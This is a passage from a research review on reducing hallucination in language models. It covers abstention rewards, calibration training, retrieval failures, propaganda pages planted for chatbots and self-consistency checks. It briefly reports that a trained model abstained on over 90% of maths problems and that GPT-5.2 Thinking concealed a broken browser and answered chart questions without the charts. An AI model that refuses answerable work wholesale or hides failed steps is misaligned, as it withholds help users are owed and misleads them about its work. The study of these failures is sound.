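Under the reward in the last row, a model could earn full marks by abstaining from every question. Chen and colleagues prevent this with a penalty for drifting from the original model, which rarely abstained. Switching to "I don't know" incurs the penalty for almost no reward on a question the model nearly always gets right, but gains almost a full point on one it nearly always gets wrong. The size of the penalty determines how much the model abstains, and developers have to find a suitable size by trial.

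### Rewards from an answer key

Wei and colleagues based the reward on an answer key, and another model judged whether each response matched it. For each question, the model in training writes a group of responses, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. With the three-way reward, an abstention scores above average when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, and below average when it contains more right ones. With the two-way reward, an abstention never scores above average, and abstentions soon almost disappeared during training.

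Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other question sets. Without documents, Llama's wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% of all questions, averaged over the four sets, while its right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. Qwen's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%. Qwen's proportional loss of right answers was largest on MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, where they fell from 7.9% to 3.6%.

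The two-way reward raised Llama's accuracy from 32.1% to 36.7%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers from 53.1% to 63.3%. Llama declined about 15% of the questions before training and none afterwards. The whole gain in accuracy could have come from guessing on those questions and getting about a third right. The three-way reward clearly raised accuracy only for Llama with retrieved documents, from 37.7% to 44.4%, so in that case training also improved how the model used the documents.

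Raising the reward for abstaining reduces wrong answers but also right ones. On CRAG with documents, Llama abstained on 15.4% of questions when the reward for abstaining was −0.5, 24.0% when it was 0 and 33.7% when it was 0.5. Wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%, while right answers fell from about 58% to 57% and then 51%. A reward of 0 gave the best net score, as expected, since the net score also counts abstentions as zero. A deployer for whom errors are more harmful might prefer the highest abstention reward.

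Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for abstaining on questions it could not answer. Before training, they sampled 256 responses to each training question and labelled the question unknown if none was correct. Abstaining on an unknown question earned 1 point. With the three-way reward, this lowered the average net score from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest that the labels went out of date as training changed which questions the model could answer.

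### Rewards for stated confidence

Every reward in the table fixes one threshold during training, although the right threshold depends on how serious an error is for each user. Damani and colleagues instead trained a model to give a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer, so a deployer can choose the threshold later. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and that score.

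If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its probability of being right, p, and at that point the reward is p². If p is 0.3, stating 30% confidence gives an average reward of 0.09, while claiming certainty gives −0.4. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

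The reward must depend on both correctness and confidence. If it depended only on the confidence estimate, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Replacing the squared gap with a logarithmic score could also favour deliberate errors. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would then earn about −0.31 on average, even if the model stated its confidence accurately, while an absurd answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

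Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and for two thirds of the questions they had removed some or all of the relevant ones. With their method, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training for accuracy. Accuracy was slightly lower, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%.

The gains were smaller on six other question sets, covering trivia, science, maths and common sense, where the average gap was 0.21, compared with 0.40 before training and 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning. A gap of 0.21 can still lead to a bad decision. If the gap is due to overconfidence, a model that reports 80% confidence is right about 59% of the time. That is close to the mismatch in the earlier example, where answering was expected to gain points but lost them.

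Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to reason about its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues gave the ordinarily trained model the longer RLCR instructions, its calibration gap on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had a gap of 0.09 even without the written analysis.

### Rewards from a fact-checker

Few real questions come with an answer key, and a long answer can contain many claims that no key covers. A developer can instead compute the reward with a program that checks claims against documents, or with a detector that reads the model's internal states.

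Ren and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models with a reward based on the reasoning as well as the answer. GPT-4o-mini split each chain of reasoning into separate facts and compared them with a knowledge base, and the reward rose with the share of facts it supported. After training, one of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, answered 57.7% of 300 SimpleQA questions wrongly, down from 78.0%. Its right answers stayed at about 1.7%, or five questions, so almost the entire drop came from refusals. Wrong answers also fell by 10 points on a Chinese version of the test, although the knowledge base was mainly in English.

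The fact-checking itself may have contributed little. Ren and colleagues removed parts of the reward one at a time:

| Reward (all include points for correct formatting) | Wrong on SimpleQA | Wrong on Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting only | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| With checked reasoning | 80.7% | 75.3% |
| With points for answers and refusals | 60.7% | 41.0% |
| With both | 57.7% | 58.3% |

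Checking the reasoning without also giving points for answers and refusals did not reduce errors. Adding the checks to those points improved the SimpleQA result by 3 percentage points, which is within chance for 300 questions, and worsened the Chinese test result by 17. When refusals lost a point instead of earning one, wrong answers on SimpleQA went back up to 78.7%. The reward for refusing explains the result better than the reasoning checks do.

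Chen and colleagues worked on ordinary user requests, including ones that call for long answers. For each training request, they collected web pages in advance. A model with 32 billion parameters then compared each response with the most relevant passages, and the reward was zero if it found a single contradiction.

After this training, the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, averaged over two tests. On PopQA, a test of obscure facts with short answers, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, and right answers fell from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3%, and right answers fell from about 49% to 44%. The average score on ten tests of other skills barely changed. These tests differed from the user requests in the training data, so the gains carry over to some degree.

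The checker flags only contradictions, so an invented detail earns the full reward if the retrieved passages don't address it. In the long-answer tests, Chen and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting a claim as correct only if evidence supported it. That makes the improvement more convincing, but more than a third of the claims still failed this standard.

### Training a model to question its own draft

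A model can also learn to check its own answers during use, without outside evidence. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriFY, a method that uses supervised fine-tuning on worked examples of checking rather than a reward. In each example, the model drafts an answer, answers a related question, then answers the original question again and compares the two answers. If the original question is what year a bridge opened, the related question might be whether it was open by 1935. The model answers if the two answers agree and abstains if they conflict.

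The drafts in these examples often contain errors, and ordinary fine-tuning would teach the model to repeat them. Altinisik and colleagues let the model see the wrong passages but exclude them from the training objective, so it learns what to do after a wrong draft without learning to write one.

Eight models with 2 to 12 billion parameters were trained with VeriFY on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The reported reductions were 9.7–53.3% in factual hallucination rates and 0.4–5.7% in recall, the share of questions a model knows that it still answers. On TriviaQA itself, with the masking that excludes everything up to the last error, right answers fell by 1 to 6 percentage points. For Gemma 2 9B, wrong answers fell from 22.0% to 10.0% of all questions and right answers from 77.0% to 74.7%.

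The gains are smaller on other questions. After training, Gemma abstained more often on HotpotQA, and 54% of the answers it gave were right, up from 44%. Models also need training examples made from their own errors or those of a closely related model. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on a Qwen model's examples abstained on only about 4% of TriviaQA questions.

VeriFY is also better suited to confabulations, which tend to change when the model answers again, than to errors that the model learned in pretraining and repeats consistently. Its training data reinforces this weakness. Altinisik and colleagues kept an example only if the draft was right and the second answer agreed, or the draft was wrong and the second answer conflicted, so they discarded every case in which the model gave the same wrong answer twice.

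### Abstaining too often and saying too little

Any of these methods can lower the number of wrong answers by making a model answer fewer questions. R-Tuning, a fine-tuning method that Wei and colleagues used for comparison, trains a model to say "I don't know" on training questions that it never gets right. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems unlike the training questions, the model abstained 91.3% of the time. Its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 6.4%, but its right answers also fell, from 83.0% to 2.4%. With TruthRL, wrong answers fell only to 12.7%, but right answers rose to 84.6%.

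One way to detect indiscriminate abstention is to compare a trained model with one that abstains equally often but at random. Random abstention removes the same proportion of right and wrong answers. The last column below shows this calculation for the published results. Knowledge probing, another comparison method, trains a model to decline questions that it previously got wrong.

| Method, model and test | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Right, if it had abstained at random |
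|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" labels, PaLM 2-S, fact questions | 43% → 36% | 57% → 22% | 25% |
| TruthRL, Llama 3.1 8B, four tests without documents | 32% → 31% | 53% → 21% | 19% |
| Binary retrieval-augmented reward, Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 20% → 18% | 71% → 27% | 10% |
| KnowRL, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, SimpleQA | 1.7% → 1.7% | 78% → 58% | 1.2% |
| VeriFY, Gemma 2 9B, TriviaQA | 77% → 75% | 22% → 10% | 66% |
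| Knowledge probing, Gemma 2 9B, TriviaQA | 77% → 64% | 22% → 7% | 55% |

The tests differ too much for the table to rank the methods, but it shows that most of the models tended to refuse questions they would have got wrong. The exception is KnowRL on SimpleQA, where random refusal at the same rate would also have left about 58% wrong answers, and the number of right answers would have differed by one or two out of 300 questions. The model got almost everything wrong to begin with, so the test is weak evidence of whether it refused the right questions.

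Whether a selective model still abstains too often depends on how harmful its errors are. Per 100 questions, knowledge probing gives about 10 fewer right answers than VeriFY and about 3 fewer wrong ones. VeriFY therefore scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 3.4 times the credit for a right one, and lower if the penalty is larger. Altinisik and colleagues call knowledge probing overly conservative, which is fair for trivia but might not be for questions about drug doses.

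A model that abstains may still be able to produce the correct answer. When Chen and colleagues required the trained Qwen3-8B to give its best guess on PopQA, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training. A deployer whose users prefer a guess to no answer could therefore require the model to give one.

In long answers, a model can lower its error rate by leaving out claims. After Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, its biographies averaged 13.6 claims, down from 30.0. The average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all the omitted claims were false. However, when the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak, the model produced very short answers that earned the reward but contained little information.

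Rewarding correct claims still leaves the model some of these shortcuts. Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with VeriScore, a reward based on the share of claims that the evidence supports. The model could increase its reward by adding true but irrelevant statements, or by replacing details with generalities that are hard to get wrong. On AlpacaEval, where another model compares answers for overall quality, the VeriScore-trained model's score fell from 54.7 to 42.2, while the model trained with the binary reward scored 53.9.

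## Retrieval: answering from documents

When someone asks about a contract the model has never seen, training can teach the model to abstain, but retrieval can supply the contract. A search program finds relevant documents, the assistant's software adds them to the model's input, and the model answers from them. Correcting a document also corrects later answers that depend on it, with no need to retrain the model.

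Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave the method its current name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a language model to a searchable index of Wikipedia and fine-tuned the combined system. It set records on three question-answering tests and wrote more specific and factual text than a comparable model that relied only on what it had learned in training.

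That system searched once for every question. The review *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (2026) describes several more flexible designs. In adaptive retrieval, the number of searches depends on how hard the question looks. In corrective retrieval, a program grades the documents and searches again if they are poor. In agentic retrieval, the model plans a series of searches and uses the results of one to write the next. Consumer products now work in similar ways. Google said in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, can issue several related searches and combine the results.

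### From a question to a cited answer

The assistant first decides whether to search, and this decision is only as good as the model's calibration.

The system then writes a search query, and the user's own words may not work well as one. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, gives an example. A bar exam question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. The underlying issue is negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, retrieved documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. To search well, the tool would have had to do part of the legal analysis before it had any documents.

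Next, a search program ranks the available passages. A keyword search favors passages that share words with the query. Many systems also use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and pick the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. A close match can still be irrelevant. When Magesh and colleagues asked the LexisNexis tool Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered a real case by a different judge. They think the search matched this case because the plaintiff's name was William Luther and the short text used the word "judge" nine times.

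The whole collection would not fit in the model's input, so the model reads only the highest-ranked passages and writes an answer with citations. Some products may add the citations only after drafting the answer. In that case, a citation points to a document that resembles the claim, but the model may have got the claim elsewhere.

### How the errors add up

Suppose an assistant searches on 90% of questions. Its searches find enough evidence 85% of the time, and the model reads that evidence correctly 95% of the time. The share of answers that rest on evidence the model has read correctly is

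0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.727

or about 73%. The model misreads good evidence on another 4%. The remaining 23.5% lack enough evidence: 10% because the assistant never searched and 13.5% because the search fell short.

The final error rate depends mostly on how the model handles that 23.5% of questions. The table is based on the assumptions that the model would guess 40% of them correctly and that the documents are accurate.

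| When evidence is lacking, the model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 72.7% | 3.8% | 23.5% | 5.0% |
| Abstains half the time | 77.4% | 10.9% | 11.8% | 12.3% |
| Always answers | 82.1% | 17.9% | 0% | 17.9% |

For the model that always answers, perfect reading would reduce wrong answers from 17.9% to 14.1%, and searching on every question would reduce them to about 13.3%. Abstaining whenever evidence is lacking would reduce them to 3.8%, but would also reduce right answers by 9.4 percentage points. A company that improves only its search engine may therefore not fix the largest source of errors.

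For a model that always abstains without evidence, searching on every question would raise wrong answers from 3.8% to 4.3%, because the model would have more evidence to misread. It would also raise right answers from 73% to 81%.

### No search, or nothing found

Skipping a search is riskiest when a fact has changed, because a model that is confident in the old version is unlikely to search for the new one.

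The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found errors of this kind in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026). Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of them by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. If an outdated answer comes from the model's weights, a developer can train the model to search more often, but if it comes from an old web page, the search program has to favor newer pages.

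Searches also fail when the collection lacks the answer. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, while Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research also search cases and statutes. In tests by Magesh and colleagues, Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of queries, compared with 18% for Lexis+ AI and 25% for Westlaw's tool. An answer counted as incomplete if the tool refused, gave an irrelevant answer or cited nothing for its main claims. When a search finds nothing, refusing to answer is better than concealing the failure, which GPT-5.2 Thinking sometimes did in OpenAI's test with a broken browser.

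### Partial evidence

A page can be on the right topic and still lack the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the documents for a question sufficient if a plausible, definitive answer can be found in them or worked out from them. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

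This test does not require the answer to be true, so a program can apply it to a user's question without an answer key. This also means that a misprinted table would still pass as sufficient. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the test to 115 deliberately hard examples, it matched human labels on 93% of them.

Joren and colleagues used these labels to sort questions from FreshQA, which covers facts that change, and from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which include questions that link several facts. The supplied documents were insufficient for 55.4% of the MuSiQue questions. When documents were insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained more than the others.

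Adding documents also made the models abstain less often overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% of questions to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Models should abstain less when documents supply the answer, so the drops are harmful only where the models gave wrong answers from insufficient documents. Joren and colleagues suggest that the presence of any document raises a model's confidence, but they did not test this.

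These models date from 2024, but newer ones also answer without evidence. When OpenAI removed the charts from questions about charts, GPT-5.2 Thinking still answered more than half of them.

Having the system abstain whenever a program labels the documents insufficient would lose some correct answers, because the leading models in the study still got 35–62% of such questions right. Sometimes they could answer without the documents, sometimes the documents supplied one missing link, and sometimes they guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, a model that gets 62% right scores better by answering than by abstaining, even if all its other answers are wrong, while a model that gets 35% right could score worse.

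Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence in a simple statistical formula that estimates the risk that the answer is wrong. The system abstains when that risk is above a cut-off the deployer sets. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of given answers that were correct by up to 2–10%, depending on the model and the questions. It made no difference for Gemma 27B on MuSiQue, where the model did so badly that confidence alone was already enough to identify most of its errors.

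After fine-tuning with "I don't know" as the answer to some training questions, the models still gave more wrong answers than abstentions. The later TruthRL experiments used different questions and penalized errors but not abstentions. In those experiments, Llama with documents abstained more often than it answered wrongly.

### When documents contradict the model

A model may repeat outdated knowledge from its training even though retrieval is supposed to override it. Magesh and colleagues asked Ask Practical Law AI when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases. It answered as if the standard were still in force, although the US Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. All three articles it cited covered that decision, and the title of one mentioned the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*. The model may have relied on its training text, which probably contained decades of material on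 the old standard. Or the software may have left out the relevant passages, since Magesh and colleagues could not see which excerpts the model received.

Always trusting the document doesn't solve the problem either, because the document may be wrong. Suppose a model is 80% likely to be right from memory, and it finds a conflicting answer on a site that is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that the model is right and the site is wrong is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. The chance that the site is right and the model is wrong is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, so the model should follow the site. If the site is right only 60% of the time, these chances become 32% and 12%, and the model should keep its own answer.

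The model therefore needs a reasonable estimate of its own accuracy and of each source's reliability. The model's errors may not be independent of the source's, either. If the training text included the same site or copies of it, agreement between the model and the page is weak evidence that both are right.

### Unreliable and planted pages

A false page affects an answer only if the search program ranks it highly and the model relies on it. Propagandists can make both more likely by publishing many pages on a subject that few reliable sites cover.

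NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells the ratings, has repeatedly tested how chatbots handle false claims in the news. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares its results from August 2024 and August 2025, a period in which chatbots gained web search. The first three columns below come from NewsGuard's results, and the others are calculated from them. In the scores, a debunked claim earns 1 point and a refusal earns 0.

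| Audit | Repeated the claim | Did not answer | Debunked it | False, of answers given | Score if an error loses 1 point | Score if an error loses 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% | 33 | −3 |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% | 30 | −40 |

NewsGuard reported in its headline that false answers had nearly doubled. It added in its press release that false answers and refusals together fell from 49% to 35%, so users also received more correct answers. If a correct answer earns one point and a false answer loses one, the two years score almost the same. If false answers lose more than that, the 2024 chatbots were better.

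Search may not explain the whole change. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), AI companies had also updated their chatbots to decline fewer prompts. Without a test that changes search and refusals separately, it is unclear how many of the new errors came from bad pages and how many from answering questions the chatbots used to refuse.

The year-on-year trend is uncertain too, because each audit uses a small set of current claims. False answers and refusals together fell from 40% of responses in NewsGuard's June 2025 report to 25% in its July 2025 *AI False Claim Monitor*. False answers alone rose from 20% in July to 35% in August, a change almost as large as the one reported over the year. In January 2026 they made up just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

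Scores for individual chatbots are based on even less evidence. Euronews (2025) describes the August design as ten claims, each in a neutral, a leading and a malicious wording, for 30 prompts per chatbot. The Decoder reported error rates of 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini, a difference of two answers. The malicious prompts are meant to get around a chatbot's safeguards, so the average overstates the risk for someone who asks an honest question.

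Some pages target the models directly. NewsGuard's May 2025 *AI Misinformation Monitor* tested chatbots on claims from the Pravda network, a group of Russian sites that NewsGuard describes as designed to infect AI models. The chatbots repeated the claims or gave no response 24% of the time.

A July 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard had more encouraging results. They asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. Each story had one neutral question and one that assumed it was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, analyzed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The test used no malicious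 prompts, so its result is not directly comparable with NewsGuard's 65%.

NPR also checked the first page of ordinary search results and counted a failure if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines when failure was narrowed to leaving a story entirely unchallenged. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Bing's missed most of them. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use and that many of the "failed" responses included useful context and links.

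In one of the failures, Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from an imitation *Le Point* video that pro-Russian sites and Russian state media had spread. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation.

Errors become more common when reliable pages are scarce, according to a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich that NPR describes. In NPR's test, Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful answers did. Those sources may have caused the failures, or Claude may have cited them because few others were available. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), an audit of six chatbots on emerging news, also found large differences in accuracy between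 regions and a reliance on distinct sets of sources.

Publishing a correct page does not always solve the problem. In a separate analysis (2026), Full Fact tested chatbots on fake images and false claims, and several gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published articles on the subject.

A source can also mislead without stating anything false. NewsGuard examined 168 answers about US elections from seven chatbots in September 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site that presents itself as local news, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. These figures measure source choice and disclosure, and the answers may still have been accurate.

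### Correct pages misread

A model can answer incorrectly even when it has the right document. When Lin and colleagues gave a small model the relevant company filings, it still got most FinanceBench questions wrong. Joren and colleagues found that larger models also gave wrong answers when the documents contained enough information to answer the question, for example because they failed to combine several facts or do the arithmetic.

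Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* (2025), an AI-written summary of a Google paper, reports how well larger models from late 2025 answered from a supplied document without making anything up. GPT-5 scored 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%.

The legal study gives the clearest breakdown of where commercial products fail. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval reduced hallucinations to nearly zero. Magesh and colleagues registered 202 legal queries in advance, ran them between March and May 2024, and scored every answer by hand. They counted an answer as accurate if it was correct and its citations supported it, and as hallucinated if it contained false information or a citation that did not support the claim. They then looked for likely causes of the errors by comparing the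 answers with the lists of retrieved documents, and some errors had more than one cause.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| *Causes, as a share of hallucinated answers* | | | |
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
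| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without documents. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI gave more incomplete answers. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with about 46% of Ask Practical Law AI's.

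Westlaw did worse than Lexis+ AI mainly because it made more reasoning errors. Multiplying each tool's hallucination rate by the share of hallucinations involving each cause shows that reasoning errors contributed to hallucinations on about 20% of all queries for Westlaw and 5% for Lexis+ AI. Poor retrieval contributed on about 7% for Westlaw and 8% for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw often found useful documents and then misread them, so a better search engine would have done little to close the gap. Its answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219, which gave each one more chances to include an error.

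Many of the misreadings confused who had said what. One court described an announcement by the company behind the online game *Second Life* that it would recognize players' intellectual property, and Westlaw presented this as the court's own finding. Westlaw also stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided about repaying a fraudulent loan. The links led to real and relevant cases, so a lawyer would have to read the case to notice the error.

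The queries were deliberately difficult, so these rates do not estimate errors in everyday legal work. The products have also changed since 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool just after the tests. The finding that similar-looking products can need different repairs should hold for longer than the rates.

### Citations that do not support the answer

Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could link every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* and still meet a narrow promise of hallucination-free citations, even though nearly all of those citations wouldn't support the answers.

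Sourcing problems were also more common than major factual errors in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed about 3,000 answers to news questions from four assistants. The journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer, according to DW (2025). According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. Sources were missing, misleading or wrongly attributed in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems such as invented details or outdated information.

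Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, which the EBU blamed largely on poor sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%, so the headline figure of 45% depends heavily on Gemini. An earlier BBC study had found significant issues in more than half of the answers, and the EBU reported some improvement since then. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still using the 2025 figures in July 2026, although the companies had since replaced the models behind the assistants.

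Counting claims instead of answers gives a lower rate. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, NPR reports. A small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated, and the rest had no citation. Some of the uncited claims may be true, but readers have no cited page to check them against.

How a product selects citations can make its answers harder to check. Westlaw marks overruled cases with a red flag. Magesh and colleagues repeatedly saw its AI tool state a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool adds citations after drafting the answer and leaves out any red-flagged case, which would keep the outdated rule in the answer but remove the warning.

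## Self-consistency and internal signs of uncertainty

A deployer with no documents to search can still look for signs of error in the model itself. A model without a firm answer tends to give different answers when asked the same question again, and its output probabilities and internal activations often differ from those behind a correct answer. Checks based on these signs measure how firm an answer is, which is only a rough guide to whether it is true.

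### Asking ten times

The simplest sign of uncertainty is disagreement between a model's answers to the same question. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, the model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. A user who asks only once won't see the disagreement.

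SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023, was an early check of this kind. It compares a response with other responses from the same model and needs only their text. A later framework, *SelfCheck-Eval*, includes a simple version that counts how often each word of a response, or a close synonym, occurs in the other responses and treats rare words as suspect. Counting words takes little compute, but it can wrongly flag an answer that is only worded differently.

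Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by grouping answers by meaning. Their method draws ten answers to the same question, with enough randomness for them to vary. A second model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. The last step is to compute the semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread over the groups:

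SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of group c, and the sum runs over all the groups. The full method computes P(c) from the model's output probabilities. If those are unavailable, a discrete version uses the share of answers in each group and performs about as well. For ten answers that split 9 to 1, the discrete version gives

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.095 + 0.230 ≈ 0.33

For ten answers that split 4, 3, 2 and 1, it gives

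−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 1.28

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten different answers give ln 10, or about 2.30. A deployer picks a cut-off, and the assistant abstains, warns the user or starts a search when the entropy exceeds it. With a cut-off of 1, the assistant would give the answer in the 9-to-1 case and withhold it in the other.

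Researchers usually score such checks by AUROC, the chance that a check rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. A perfect check scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.790. Entropy over exact wordings averaged 0.691, so grouping answers by meaning added about 0.1. Showing the model its own sampled answers and asking whether the main one was true averaged 0.698. The models were from 2023, and this last method seemed to improve with model size.

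The grouping step can wrongly separate compatible answers. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The comparison treated these as different meanings, so the entropy was high.

Long answers need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they cover. Farquhar and colleagues had a model split each biography into claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then drew three new answers to each question and computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. On 150 claims from GPT-4 about 21 little-known people, this method beat asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

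### Two answers instead of ten

Kalai and colleagues tested a less compute-intensive check on newer models. In February 2026, they asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered each question twice, independently, then read both answers and judged whether they were consistent. If they were, the system returned the first answer. Otherwise, it returned "I don't know".

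The share of wrong answers is the difference between two published scores. The score with no penalty for errors is accuracy, and the score with a one-point penalty is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers. Without the check, Gemini scored 0.71 and 0.43, so 28% of its answers were wrong. With the check, it scored 0.61 and 0.52, so 9% were wrong. The table shows the same calculation for all four models. Rounding in the published scores could change these figures by about one percentage point.

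| Model | Right, without → with the check | Wrong, without → with | Abstained, without → with | Right, if it had abstained as often at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 30% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 30% |

For every model, the check removed more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5 lost about one right answer for every four wrong ones, and Gemini lost one for every two. Gemini's loss would be worth accepting if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about half the credit for a right one. At a penalty of three points, however, only Gemini would score clearly above zero with the check, at 34. GPT-5 would score about 0, Grok −9 and Claude −26, so a program that never answered would do about as well as GPT-5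 and better than Grok and Claude.

In these runs, the question did not include a scoring rule for errors. Kalai and colleagues also ran versions that did. In one, abstaining earned half the credit of a right answer, which creates the same incentives as a one-point penalty for a wrong answer. When the rule gave no credit for abstaining, the second step changed so that the model picked the better of its two answers when they conflicted, instead of abstaining.

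| Model | No penalty, rule stated | One-point penalty, rule not stated | One-point penalty, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 73 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 50 → 51 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
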